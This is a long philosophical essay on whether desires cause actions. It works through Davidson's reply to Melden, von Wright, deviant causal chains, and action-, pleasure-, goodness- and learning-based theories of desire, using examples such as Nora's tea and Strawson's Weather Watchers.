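"The desire Nora had when she got off the train" satisfies the first two requirements, and "a strong desire" arguably satisfies the third. Desires may well fail the fourth, at least until neuroscientists can tell a desire for wine from a desire for caviar by looking at the brain. But the fourth requirement is the hardest to justify, because the example of the spark and the vapour gives no reason to think that we must be able to identify a cause by examining it alone.

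### Whether causes need independent descriptions

There are also reasons to doubt the weaker requirements. Cam takes one from David Pears, who pointed out that a wish in a fairy story can bring about what was wished for, even though the storyteller describes it only as a wish for that thing to happen. Such stories are hard to believe, but they are coherent. Cam's own example is telekinesis. Suppose a woman claims she can move a spoon across a table by an effort of will, and the only description anyone can give of this effort is "willing the spoon to move". Most of us would expect the claim to fail under careful observation, but it would be absurd to dismiss it without observation just because no one can describe her effort without mentioning the spoon.

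J. L. Mackie identified the error in Melden's reasoning about volitions in *The Cement of the Universe*, and his point also applies to desires. Hume's principle requires that a cause could occur without its effect. Nora's desire to fill the kettle meets this requirement. Its content includes a description of the action, but she may still have the desire and never fill the kettle.

Cam adapts another argument from M. C. Bradley, about the number of events. When a ball rolls from one end of a line to the other, there is an event for each point on the way, namely the ball's rolling up to that point, and this event leads to the ball's rolling on from there. The line has uncountably many points, so even an infinite list could not include them all. But every description is a finite string of words from a finite vocabulary, so one infinite list could include every possible description. There are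 therefore more events than descriptions. Some events have no description of their own, let alone one that leaves out their effects, but presumably they still have effects.

Browne (1975), in *Can Desires Be Causes of Actions?*, tried to argue from the single assumption that causal relations are contingent, meaning that they could have failed to hold. Suppose that *A* causes *B* in certain conditions, but that we can identify *A* only as "the cause of *B* in those conditions". Saying that *A* occurred in those conditions and *B* did not would then be self-contradictory. Browne inferred that we must be able to identify any real cause in some other way. But as Cam observes, if "the cause of *B*" correctly describes *A*, then *A* did cause *B*, even if we have no other description of *A*.

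Cam goes further and rejects part of Hume's principle. He argues that if we explain "It is conceivable that either could occur without the other" in terms of what descriptions imply, it requires cause and effect to be described independently. He thinks this requirement is false, so he keeps only the claim that a cause and its effect are two things. Mackie keeps the whole principle but applies it to the occurrences themselves. On either view, a desire can cause an action so long as it is not the same thing as the action. A state that disposes someone to act would meet this condition, but a desire that consisted of behaviour would not, which was Braddon-Mitchell's objection to the behaviourist account of jealousy.

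### Davidson's reply

Melden also argued that an action and its motive are not two things. He imagined a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a junction. When we learn that his motive is to tell other drivers he is about to turn, we learn that he is signalling. According to Melden, we then have a fuller description of the action, not knowledge of an earlier event that produced it. In this version of the argument, the motive cannot cause the action because they are one event under two descriptions, and no event can cause itself.

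*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints the 1963 essay in which Davidson answered Melden. Davidson agrees that when we give someone's reason for an action, we often redescribe the action. But we also redescribe events by mentioning their causes. Calling an injury a burn, for example, describes it by its cause, and nobody concludes that the injury and its cause are the same event.

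Davidson also argues that reasons *must* be causes. People can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. Both desires make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner may be mistaken about which of them led to it. So a desire can make sense of an action without explaining it. Davidson thinks the difference is causation, and he challenges his opponents to account for it in some other way. One of them, Stuart Hampshire, had called the connection between reasons and action "altogether mysterious".

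Davidson's general reply depends on distinguishing events from their descriptions. A man comes home and flips a switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has done only one thing, which we have described in four ways. Causal relations hold between events, however we describe them, whereas logical relations hold between descriptions or the statements that contain them.

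To see why this matters, suppose that a stone hit a window, and call the impact *A* and the breaking of the window *B*. We can then reason as follows:

1. *A* caused *B*.
2. So *A* is the cause of *B*.
3. If we put "the cause of *B*" in place of "*A*" in the first statement, we get "The cause of *B* caused *B*."

We need evidence about the stone and the window to know that the first statement is true. The last statement is true because of what its words mean, provided that *B* had a cause. Yet both statements are about the same impact and the same breaking. A logical connection between two descriptions therefore doesn't rule out a causal connection between the events, because renaming the impact can't change whether it broke the window.

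One event can also cause another when the descriptions we give of them have no interesting connection. Davidson imagines that a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on the first page then caused the event reported on the second. He uses this example to answer another objection, that causes require general laws and there are no strict laws about what people do when they want something. There is also no law about events reported on those pages, yet one caused the other. Davidson holds that if one event causes another, some law covers them both, but it may describe them in quite different terms, such as those of physics.

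Davidson also argues that the apparent connection between "I wanted to turn on the light" and "I turned on the light" is only grammatical. The second sentence refers to a particular event, which happened at a precise moment and in a particular way. But the speaker did not want that event in all its detail. He would equally have got what he wanted if he had turned on the light a second later, or with his other hand.

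### If wanting is a disposition to act

A more difficult case for Davidson arises if wanting is itself a disposition to act. The logical connection then comes from the concept that we use to explain the action, and not from an artificial phrase such as "the cause of *B*". Suppose that "Nora wants tea" means that she would do anything that she believed would get her some. We can then argue:

*Nora would do anything that she believed would get her tea.*

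*She believes that filling the kettle would get her tea.*

*Therefore she fills the kettle.*

The conclusion follows from Nora's desire and belief by logic alone, so causation seems to have no role. Cam calls this the entailment version of the argument. It needs qualifications, since Nora may have a stronger desire to do something else, or someone may stop her. Cam notes that a clause about stronger desires brings the notion of desire back into the definition. But he does not rely on this difficulty, and allows that a suitably qualified definition might make the entailment hold.

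Davidson points out that explanations of this kind are familiar. "This lump was soluble in water, and someone put it in water" implies, other things being equal, that the lump dissolved, yet putting it in water still caused it to dissolve. But he concedes that solubility does not explain much, because we define it by the dissolving it is supposed to explain. We would learn more from a property such as the lump's crystalline structure, whose connection with dissolving we could discover only by experiment.

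He rejected the purely dispositional analysis of desire because he did not think desires explain actions in this rather trivial way. We define solubility by a single test, but desires also show in feelings, and in actions they give no reason for, as when Nora drums her fingers while the kettle boils. She also generally knows that she wants tea without having to observe what she does.

Charles Taylor, who defended the dispositional analysis, denied that desire has anything like a crystalline structure that we could discover. He argued that we cannot even imagine identifying a state without mentioning any disposition and still recognising it as the desire for a particular thing.

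Cam leaves that dispute open, but he thinks Davidson's considerations do not show what Davidson needs them to show. If a desire shows itself in feelings as well as in action, an analysis of desire should mention feelings, but it does not follow that the analysis can leave out the disposition to act. Suppose "Nora wants tea" means that she would do anything she believed would get her tea *and* that she would feel disappointed without it. If she believes that filling the kettle will get her tea, it still follows that she fills it. Nora also knows what she wants without observing herself, but this does not help Davidson, since what she knows may partly be that she is disposed to get tea.

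This criticism seems correct, and it also applies to functionalist definitions that include pleasure or attention as well as action. But Cam thinks that Davidson did not need to reject the dispositional analysis. The entailment would rule out causation only if it held under *every* description of the desire and the belief. It does not, because they might also be correctly described as "the want I had at noon" and "the belief I formed on first reading Hume", and nothing follows from these descriptions about what the person did. Likewise, "The flash of lightning that killed the cow occurred" entails that the cow died, but the flash still caused its death. Davidson had assumed that the descriptions that show an action to be reasonable must also show the reason and the action to be logically independent. Cam argues that a different pair of descriptions can show their independence.

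### Von Wright's test of independent verification

G. H. von Wright agreed with Melden's conclusion but thought that he and others had argued for it badly. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he accepted that an intention can be logically independent of whether anyone carries it out, even if we have to describe it by its object. He based his own version of the argument on how we *find out* about intentions and actions. It uses a pattern of reasoning that philosophers call a practical syllogism, which in Nora's case would run:

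*Nora intends to make tea.*

*She thinks that filling the kettle is the only way to make it.*

*Therefore she sets about filling the kettle.*

Von Wright added clauses to cover people who forget the time or are prevented from acting. He then asked how we could verify each part of the argument. To check whether Nora intends to make tea, we might watch what she does in the kitchen. But to establish that she is filling the kettle to make tea, rather than to see whether it leaks, we have to know what she intends. Von Wright argued that if we cannot settle either question without the other, the intention and the action are not logically independent, and so one cannot cause the other. He thought the argument becomes conclusive only after the action has occurred, when we look back to explain it.

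Cam reports a counterexample from Bradley. Suppose we know that a man noted exactly one praiseworthy intention in his diary yesterday, that he records only intentions he has really formed, and that he formed exactly one belief yesterday about what he would need to do. We can then verify that the intention and the belief exist without knowing whether he acted on them.

We can also verify an action without verifying a particular intention behind it. Jaegwon Kim gives the example of a man who has already decided to go to Cincinnati and then decides to visit his in-laws while he is there. Someone who knew only his original purpose could establish that he was setting off for Cincinnati intentionally. Von Wright replied that the man's later intention does not explain the journey because it is conditional: he intends to see his in-laws *if* he goes. Cam answers that we can change the example so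 that either purpose alone would have been enough to make him go.

His more basic objection is that causes do not have to meet this test, because one state can cause another whether or not anyone has a separate way of detecting each.

*Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* (1977) acknowledges that the argument had fallen into disrepute, but offers a new formulation meant to escape the objections to four earlier ones. The paper allows that causal theorists could modify their theory to avoid most of the argument's force, but contends that they would then be unable to gather evidence for it. Melden, by contrast, thought that the causal theory contradicted itself.

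### Dormitive power and magnets

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which means a power to put people to sleep. If wanting tea is a disposition to get tea, then "Nora got tea because she wanted some" may seem equally uninformative. Davidson's reply doesn't remove this worry, since someone can accept that desires cause actions and still doubt that we learn anything from hearing about the desire.

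Even the doctor's answer has some content, since it implies that the opium puts people to sleep, and not the warm drink they took with it. Similarly, Davidson notes that "Placing it in water caused it to dissolve" does not entail that the thing is soluble in water, so we learn something more when we hear that it is. The explanation of what Nora did has much more content than either of these. It implies that she was not making tea for a guest, that she would have stopped at a café if she had passed one, and that she would have left the kettle alone if she had thought the caddy was empty. But it does not explain how her desire produced the movements of her arm, just as the doctor's answer does not explain how opium works.

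Sayre-McCord argues that Davidson's reply makes a related problem worse. Even if logical relations hold only between descriptions, explanations use descriptions too. The hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe, but its being reported on page 5 had nothing to do with the damage. Similarly, one could accept that a state of Nora's brain moved her arm and was a desire for tea, but doubt that its being a desire for tea made any difference.

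He begins his own answer by accepting that desires are conceptually connected with action. Suppose that Isolde wants to see her beloved alone more than she wants anything that competes with this, and that she thinks it best, all things considered, to sneak out of her room. If she makes no attempt to leave, and she has not changed her plans or misunderstood her situation, we conclude that we were wrong about what she wanted or believed, not that we had relied on a false law of psychology. The claim applies only to what Sayre-McCord calls *occurrent* wants, which have prevailed over their competitors. If Nora gets up to make tea, her wish to stay under her blanket is not occurrent in this sense.

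One might object that people sometimes have a desire and a relevant belief but fail to put them together, as Davidson says in a 1973 essay. Nora might want tea, know that there is some in the cupboard, and for a while not make the connection. Sayre-McCord can reply that her want and belief are not yet occurrent in his sense, or that something in her has malfunctioned. This preserves the conceptual connection, but it means that we sometimes cannot say that she had an occurrent want until we see whether she acts.

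Sayre-McCord then argues that conceptual and causal connections also occur together in ordinary science. Before anyone had a theory of electromagnetism, people identified magnets by what they did. If a rock failed to attract iron filings, it was not a magnet, the filings were not iron, or something was interfering. People needed no separate law to link magnets with the movement of filings, because that link was part of what "magnet" meant. Yet magnets did cause filings to move, and it was informative to learn that a magnet had moved them and not a ghost.

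Sayre-McCord explains this with Aristotle's distinction between nominal and real definitions. A nominal definition gives us a way of picking something out to study, and a real definition says what the thing turns out to be. People picked out jade by its colour and its hard, smooth texture, and later learned that they had been using the word for two different minerals. Sayre-McCord thinks that our definitions of desire and belief in terms of what they do are at least nominal definitions. When we explain an action by a desire, we assume that there is something in the person for psychologists to discover, just as people who talked about magnets assumed that there was something in the rock. This also suggests that the doctor's mistake is to treat "dormitive power" as the end of the inquiry.

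Sayre-McCord concludes that Hume's principle does not hold for things we define by what they do. A defender of Hume need not accept this, because the rock we call a magnet could have existed without attracting anything, though we would not then have called it a magnet. The conceptual connection is between the *word* "magnet" and the attraction of iron, while Hume's principle, as Mackie understands it, is about the rock and the iron filings. So the example supports Davidson's distinction between events and descriptions more than it refutes Hume. It also shows that a good causal explanation can describe something by its typical effects.

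The example alone does not show that being a desire *for tea* affects what Nora's state causes. Sayre-McCord suggests that functionalists can explain how it could, because on their view a state is about tea partly because of its causal relations to tea, to other mental states and to behaviour. The desire's content would then help explain its effects. This works only if causal relations can determine what a mental state is about, and he acknowledges that this kind of functionalism faces well-known problems.

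### The climber and the rope

In 1963 Davidson hoped to use the idea that desires can cause actions to define an intentional action, roughly as behaviour caused by a suitable desire and belief. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he explained why he no longer expected to find such a definition.

He imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief might unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. The desire and belief have then caused the behaviour they gave him a reason for, but he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

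Sometimes the deviation happens outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted to kill his victim and caused the death by trying to, yet we would hesitate to say that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that for the killing to be intentional, the events must follow, at least roughly, the steps of the agent's practical reasoning. These events did not, because the gunman expected the bullet to hit the victim and it missed.

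Davidson was not sure whether this proposal could deal with the pigs, but he thought the climber raised an insurmountable problem. The climber's hands do just what he had thought of their doing, but something goes wrong between his desire and their movement. We might require his desire and belief to make him want to loosen his hold, and this further desire to make him loosen it. But the further desire might itself shake his nerves, so we would still have to say *how* it must cause the movement. Davidson despaired of spelling this out.

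Sayre-McCord describes a case in which a desire has its effect through another person. Isolde wants to be alone with Tristan and thinks this will be possible only if nobody notices her leaving. Tristan knows this, so he carries her off while she sleeps. Her desire is part of the reason she leaves unnoticed, but she has not done anything.

Desires can still be causes in such cases. The climber's desire causes his hands to loosen, and if he had calmly let go to save himself, it might have caused that too. But the cases show that we cannot define acting on a desire merely as the desire causing the right behaviour. The climber has the desire in both versions, so the difficulty is more directly about the definition of action than of desire.

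But theorists who define a desire as a disposition to *act* cannot ignore this problem. If they then explain acting as behaving in a way that one's desires have caused appropriately, their definition is circular. If they talk only of bodily movements, then a disposition to let go of ropes out of sheer nerves counts as much as a disposition to let go on purpose. Functionalists may be in a better position, because they can appeal to the other dispositions that come with a desire. The climber's desire would also dispose him to look for a ledge where the other man could stand, and nervousness alone would not. This may be enough to identify what he wants, but it does not explain what makes a particular loosening of his hands intentional.

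### Desire and fragility

Another objection to treating desires as causes is that causes are events, while a desire is a state or a disposition. Davidson replies that we often explain an event by mentioning a state, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack or that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He accepts that some event must also have set off the collapse, though we may not know what it was. When the driver raises his arm, the event that sets off the action is probably his noticing that the turn is coming up. In other cases it is the start of the desire itself, as when someone sees a melon and suddenly wants to eat it.

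This suggests that Nora's desire explains her action the way a glass's fragility explains its breaking. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, describes this as the most common view among philosophers today. On this view, desires are dispositions, and they explain the actions that manifest them just as other dispositions explain their manifestations. Since most philosophers regard dispositions as causal conditions of their manifestations, they regard desires as causal conditions of actions. Alvarez examines the view by considering an apparent difference, which she thinks is important, between desires and the dispositions of inanimate things.

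Desire might differ from fragility in at least two ways. When something strikes a fragile glass hard enough, the glass breaks unless something interferes. Nora can notice the kettle, want tea and decide to finish her chapter first, and her decision does not seem to interfere in the way a protective coating does. Her desire also shows why filling the kettle seemed worth doing to her, whereas fragility does not show that there was any point in the glass's breaking. Davidson accepts this second difference but thinks it only distinguishes one kind of causal explanation from others.

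John Hyman, like some other philosophers, thinks that desires are dispositions, and he uses this idea to deal with deviant causal chains. A disposition can cause something without manifesting itself in it. Suppose that a removal man is so anxious about carrying a fragile vase that he trips and drops it into a pond. The vase sinks because it is fragile, in a sense, but sinking is not a manifestation of fragility. Similarly, we might say that the climber's desire to be rid of the other man causes his hands to loosen, but that the loosening does not manifest the desire as it would if he let go on purpose.

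This describes the difference well, but it assumes we can say what counts as a manifestation of a desire. Davidson observed that desires show in feelings, and in actions that they give no reason for. Nora's drumming fingers are a sign that she wants tea, and the climber's trembling hands may be a sign of how badly he wants to be rid of the weight. So we need to say what makes an action a case of acting *on* a desire, as well as a manifestation of it. No such question arises about the glass, which can only break.

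## Counterexamples: behaviour without desire, and desire without behaviour

The climber whose nerves loosened his hands did want to be rid of the other man's weight. Dennis Stampe described a similar case in which the desire is missing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double fault, which means missing both his serves and losing the point. The thought makes him nervous. Nerves sometimes make people do what they dread, so he becomes disposed to serve that way even though he doesn't want to double fault.

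This case is harder than that of the woman who stutters, because her beliefs made no difference to her stuttering. If the player came to believe that a high toss would ruin his serve, he might start tossing the ball too high. His disposition follows his beliefs, so he seems to count as desiring to ruin his serve even if to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will probably lead to *p*.

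But the definition says "whatever", and a player who wanted to double fault, perhaps because he had bet against himself, would also be disposed to step over the baseline as he served, or to hit the ball into the net on purpose, whereas a merely nervous player would not. This seems a fair answer to the case as Stampe describes it, but we can imagine nerves bad enough to give the player some tendency to do *anything* he believed would lead to a fault. Even then we would hardly say that he wanted one. We would say that his belief was producing his behaviour in the wrong way, and, as with the climber, it is difficult to say what the right way is without mentioning desire.

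### Desires as states with a function

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining desires as states that have the *function* of producing action. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when disease stops it from pumping well. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function. Similarly, the player's belief that he will double fault may happen to cause a double fault, but that isn't the belief's function, so it is not a desire to double fault. This theory also allows for a desire that doesn't dispose anyone to act, much as a diseased heart may fail to pump.

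So what Nora wants depends on more than what she is now disposed to do. Suppose a state gets its function from what states of its kind did for a creature's ancestors, as hearts presumably do. A perfect copy of Nora that formed by chance yesterday would fill the kettle just as she does, but it would want nothing, because it has no ancestors. Some philosophers accept this result, but they can no longer say that wanting is just being disposed to act. They must also explain what function desires have when they have never led to success, such as the desire to build a perpetual motion machine. They can answer that the function belongs to the whole system that produces action, which does its job by satisfying whatever desires the person has.

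### Acting from duty

Suppose Nora visits a great-aunt every month. The visits bore her, and she goes only because she thinks she ought to. If the trains aren't running she takes the bus, so she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her there. Yet she might well say she doesn't want to go.

Philosophers such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something to be good or obligatory can move a person to act without help from a desire. If they are right, the action-based theory fails to distinguish such judgements from desires. Appealing to functions doesn't solve the problem, because moving people to act may be part of the function of a judgement of duty too.

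One reply is that Nora does want to go, in the thin sense in which people want to do whatever they do intentionally. People ordinarily use "want" this way. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley imagines cleaners at an office door who, when asked what they want, say they want to empty the bin. Nobody would take them to mean that they were looking forward to it. But in this sense Nora wants to visit her aunt just as she wants tea, so explaining how the two differ requires looking beyond her dispositions to act.

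The action-based theorist could argue instead that beliefs can't move anyone by themselves, so there must be a desire behind Nora's sense of duty, perhaps a desire to do the right thing. Unless a separate theory of belief supports this claim, the only evidence for the further desire may be that she visits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist willing to concede more can add a disposition to feel pleasure to the definition of desire. This would exclude Nora's visits, but desire would no longer be a matter of action alone.

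### The man who turns on radios

A disposition to act can also seem insufficient for desire when it comes from neither nerves nor duty. Warren Quinn published the best-known example in 1993, and Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker quote it in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, or as a means to some other end.

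Quinn argued that the radio man's state does nothing to make his behaviour reasonable, even from his own point of view. Quinn thought a desire can make behaviour reasonable only if it involves seeing some good in its object. Many philosophers have concluded that the radio man does not really want to turn on radios.

Döring and Eker doubt that what Quinn's radio man lacks is a belief that turning on radios is good. Adding that he believes it to be good in itself makes him no easier to understand, because we then have to explain a bizarre belief as well as bizarre behaviour. They think Quinn left out too much for anyone to judge whether the man has a desire. He might have a compulsion, running from one radio to the next while the urge wrecks his other plans, and feeling that these movements happen to him. In that case he has no desire. But he might instead plan his day around radios. Desires,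 unlike compulsions, dispose people to form long-term intentions, to fit them in with their other plans and to adopt general policies. If the radio man has these dispositions too, he wants the radios on, even though his goal is absurd.

To reply this way is to give up the claim that a disposition to do what one believes will bring about *p* is enough for desiring *p*. Döring and Eker accept this and claim only that the disposition is necessary. Lauria and Deonna question whether having a *policy* of turning on radios would make the man any less puzzling than believing it good would. It probably would not, but we can recognise that someone is pursuing a goal even when the goal baffles us, and his planning for it is good evidence that he is. Lauria and Deonna's other point is harder to answer. An odd action can still be justified from the agent's point of view, and a woman who saw turning on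 radios as good would arguably be irrational not to do it.

### Wanting what nobody can bring about

Other counterexamples challenge the claim that the disposition is even necessary for desire, because people seem to want things that no action could bring about. Someone might want never to have been born, or want pi to be rational (a ratio of two whole numbers), which it is not. In Döring and Eker's version of the second example, a mathematician in ancient Greece wants pi to turn out *irrational*. Pi is irrational, but nothing he could do would contribute to that.

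Milligan adds the examples of wanting to know what it is like to be a bat and wanting something to happen on another planet. He calls a desire "helpless" if the person can do nothing to fulfil it. Some helpless desires are deep, such as a bereaved man's desire to have his wife back when he knows he can't. His grief will probably show in what he does, but nothing he does could satisfy the desire. Other helpless desires are whimsical, such as wanting the sun to shine on some day in the remote future. A person with a whimsical desire doesn't value the outcome for its own sake or think it would make anyone's life better or worse.

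Milligan argues that whimsical desires can have a "borrowed seriousness" that makes them more than idle speculation. Suppose your best friend has written a paper arguing that some strange stuff on a distant planet is really water. You want him to be right, so if you understand his theory, you want the stuff to be water. You have no other interest in it, so you won't gaze at the night sky in frustration. You may be disposed to ask how the reviewers liked the paper, but that has more to do with your friend's success than with what the stuff is made of. This seems to be a sincere desire that involves no disposition to act.

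Galen Strawson went further in *Mental Reality* (1994) by imagining creatures that cannot act at all. His Weather Watchers are intelligent beings, rooted to the surface of their planet, who have sensations, beliefs and emotions and take a profound interest in the local weather. They lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour and "are not even disposed to behave in any way". They can't perform mental acts either, so thoughts and images come to them but they cannot call one up. Strawson claims that they can still want the sun to shine, even though they know they have no influence on the weather.

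The Weather Watchers are not like paralysed people. As Milligan says, a paralysed person still has dispositions to act, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating. We can describe paralysis as an obstacle between those dispositions and the movements they would normally produce. The Weather Watchers face no such obstacle, because they were never the kind of creature that acts.

### Desires and wishes

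Perhaps these are wishes rather than desires. According to Döring and Eker, a person desires *p* only if there is at least one kind of action that she hasn't ruled out as a way to help bring *p* about. This condition is weak, because she can meet it without having any helpful action in mind. She fails it only if she is convinced that nothing she could do in any possible situation would help. The Greek mathematician and the Weather Watchers are convinced of this, so on this account they have wishes.

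The distinction fits some ordinary usage, since people say "I wish I had never been born" but seldom "I want never to have been born". But suppose Nora has recorded a football match and watches it that evening without knowing the score. She knows that nothing can now affect the result, so by Döring and Eker's condition she can't want her team to win. If she had first thought the match was live, her desire would have become a wish when she learned that it was a recording, even if she went on caring just as much. Anyone who accepts this condition has to accept that desire is a less natural category than it seemed, because a change of belief can stop a state from being a desire without changing anything else that matters to the person.

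Calling these states wishes also raises the question of what a wish is. If a Weather Watcher can wish for sun without being disposed to do anything, then caring how things turn out does not depend on being disposed to act, and the same might be true of the caring in an ordinary desire. Döring and Eker avoid this conclusion by holding that wishes also involve dispositions to act.

### Dispositions without an occasion

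On that view, the mathematician is disposed to act but never has occasion to. If he came to think that sacrificing an ox would make pi irrational, he would presumably sacrifice one. The definition requires only that he would act if he held that belief, however foolish it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a reply of this kind to Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, and adds that reasonable people are unlikely to act on such dispositions.

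Wall discusses a difficulty about what he calls "self-passive" desires. A candidate may want a committee to choose her without her having to do anything, and a parent may want a child to pass her exams on her own. If these people are disposed to bring about what they want, they seem disposed to act in ways that would prevent it. Döring and Eker answer that the candidate is disposed to keep out of the way. If she heard that a well-connected uncle was about to make phone calls on her behalf, she would ask him not to. This answer is convincing, and it also works for Roughley's example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted. She will keep quiet, and she may well signal to the child's father to do the same.

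Milligan thinks the general strategy makes it too easy to count as having a disposition. Gandhi would have attempted mass murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the conditions for it were right, but it is absurd to say that he was disposed to commit it. Milligan therefore says that the conditions that trigger a disposition must not include changes in the agent's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome.

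The restriction on beliefs about what is desirable seems right, and it is enough to handle the Gandhi case. The other restriction is more doubtful. Suppose Nora wants tea but doesn't know that the café on the corner sells it. If she found out, she would go in. Milligan says she is not yet disposed to go in, only disposed to acquire that disposition. He knows that some philosophers regard this distinction as a quibble, and replies that it matters in ethics, where we blame people less for what they might become disposed to do than for what they are already disposed to do. But wanting tea normally includes being ready to act on whatever one learns about where to get it. If that readiness counts as a disposition in Nora, it should count as one in the mathematician too.

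The Weather Watchers are a harder case, because they could not act even if they believed that something would help. Strawson held that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning a thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates this with a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up an opera-goer has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if someone first organised it into an opera-goer.

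Döring and Eker reply with Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain. They compare two statements:

1. If Wendy thought that imagining a snow shower would help to bring one about, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a snow shower.
2. If Wendy thought that imagining a rain shower would help to bring one about, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine a rain shower.

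Statement 1 seems true and statement 2 false, so Wendy seems to be disposed towards snow and not towards rain, though she could never manifest this disposition. But Wendy is necessarily unable to make herself imagine anything, so both statements begin with an impossible condition. On the standard theory of such conditionals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "If A were so, B would be so" is automatically true when A is impossible, because there is no possible situation in which A holds and B doesn't. Both statements would then be true, and Wendy would be no more disposed towards snow than towards rain.

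Döring and Eker reject this part of the standard theory. Even if they are right, we seem to accept statement 1 only because we already know that Wendy longs for snow. That suggests that her longing explains what she would do, rather than *consisting* in it. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the metaphysical assumptions behind the objections to action-based theories, and perhaps that work will make dispositions like Wendy's acceptable. But a disposition that could never show itself is very different from the toddler's straining towards a biscuit, which made the theory attractive.

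### Mental activity as action

A third way to keep desire tied to action is to count mental activity as well as outward behaviour. In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay argues that to desire an end is to engage in mental activity aimed at bringing it about. He describes Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but is too decent ever to show it, even in how he looks at her. When someone offers Jason a job abroad, he may briefly weigh the separation from Libby as a reason to refuse, before recoiling from the thought. Finlay counts this weighing as a way of protecting the end, and so as a sign of the desire.

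The most basic activity of this kind is looking for means. Finlay thinks people do this automatically, even when they want something they know to be impossible, such as a change in the past. Some process of thought has to bring to mind that nothing can be done, and he regards this process as a rudimentary search.

Jason is a good case for Finlay, since weighing and planning are things people do. The cases of impossible ends are less persuasive, because being reminded that nothing can be done is not much like trying to do something. The Weather Watchers also remain a problem because they cannot perform mental acts. Finlay must either deny that they have desires or count thoughts that merely occur to them as activity, and if he does the second, it is hard to see what the word "activity" adds. Finlay's account also makes desire much less public, since nobody but Jason could ever know about Jason's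 desire.

### Pleasure

Strawson thinks that desire is essentially connected with feeling. On a simple pleasure-based theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. The Weather Watchers count as wanting sunshine because it would delight them. The theory also accounts naturally for the difference between Nora's tea and her visits to her aunt.

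Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers refute action-based theories, but he uses the same method against Strawson. If we can remove the Watchers' capacity to act and leave their desires in place, he argues, we should be able to remove their pleasure and displeasure too. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" would still set standards for the weather and notice whether it met them, without feeling anything about it. Strawson has the intuition that such beings would desire nothing, but Roughley finds no argument for it.

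Roughley also gives more familiar counterexamples. Jock takes cold showers because he thinks they are good for his health. He wants to take them but expects no pleasure from them. A defender could restrict the theory to things we want for their own sake, but we want most things for the sake of something else. Conversely, there may be experiences available only on Alpha Centauri that we would enjoy enormously but can hardly want now, because we have no concept of them. Some philosophers also object that getting what we want typically *causes* pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect.

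Roughley, following Anthony Kenny, proposes that to want *p* is to have the attitude that someone expresses by saying "Let it be the case that *p*." This account applies equally to Jock, the cleaners and the Disaffected Weather Watchers. But without any of the attitude's usual effects, it is difficult to say how having it differs from imagining that one has it.

### Apparent goodness

Other philosophers agree with Quinn that desire involves seeing something as good. The simplest version of this view, which may go back to Socrates, is that to desire *p* is to believe that *p* is good. David Lewis argued that this leads to inconsistency within decision theory, because a rational person revises beliefs and desires differently in response to new evidence. His opponents have responded by reformulating the view.

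There are less technical objections. Rats want to get away from cats but presumably have no beliefs about goodness. Döring and Eker imagine someone at a business meeting who remembers a joke that is offensive and not even funny. He may want to tell it while believing that nothing good would come of it. Pollyanna, the incurable optimist, may persuade herself that going to prison is good because she will have time to read, but she doesn't *want* to go.

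Stampe and Graham Oddie therefore hold that to desire *p* is for *p* to *seem* good, much as one line can look longer than another even when we know they are equal. This explains how people can keep wanting things against their better judgement. It does not help with Pollyanna, to whom prison may well seem good. It also has trouble with desires that last through dreamless sleep, when nothing seems good to the sleeper. Most people want to live long and healthy lives, for example, and they still want this while they sleep. Stampe and Oddie could reply that sleepers are disposed to have things seem good to them when they wake, but they would then need to revise the theory, because being disposed to have something seem good is different from its seeming good.

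### Attention and learning

On Scanlon's theory, a person has a desire for *p* in the "directed-attention sense" if the thought of *p* keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that she keeps noticing considerations that seem to count in favour of *p*. Nora, on her train, meets this condition if she keeps thinking how warming a cup of tea would be. Scanlon offers this only as a sufficient condition for desire, and it fits desires active at the moment better than those that last through sleep.

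The main difficulty with defining desire by attention to reasons in favour of what is desired is that desire also directs attention to many other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. She will notice news about the game, chances to find out the score and people talking about it, but few of these are reasons in favour of a win. It seems arbitrary to define desire by one kind of attention and treat the others as side effects.

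Learning-based theories start from a process in the brain by which getting more or less reward than expected changes what an animal tends to do in similar circumstances. Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that desires determine which states of affairs drive this kind of learning. Schroeder developed the idea into a complete theory, on which to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. On this view, Nora wants tea because representing herself as having tea counts as a reward in the learning process. Her trips to the kettle and her pleasure are normal effects of the desire but not part of it.

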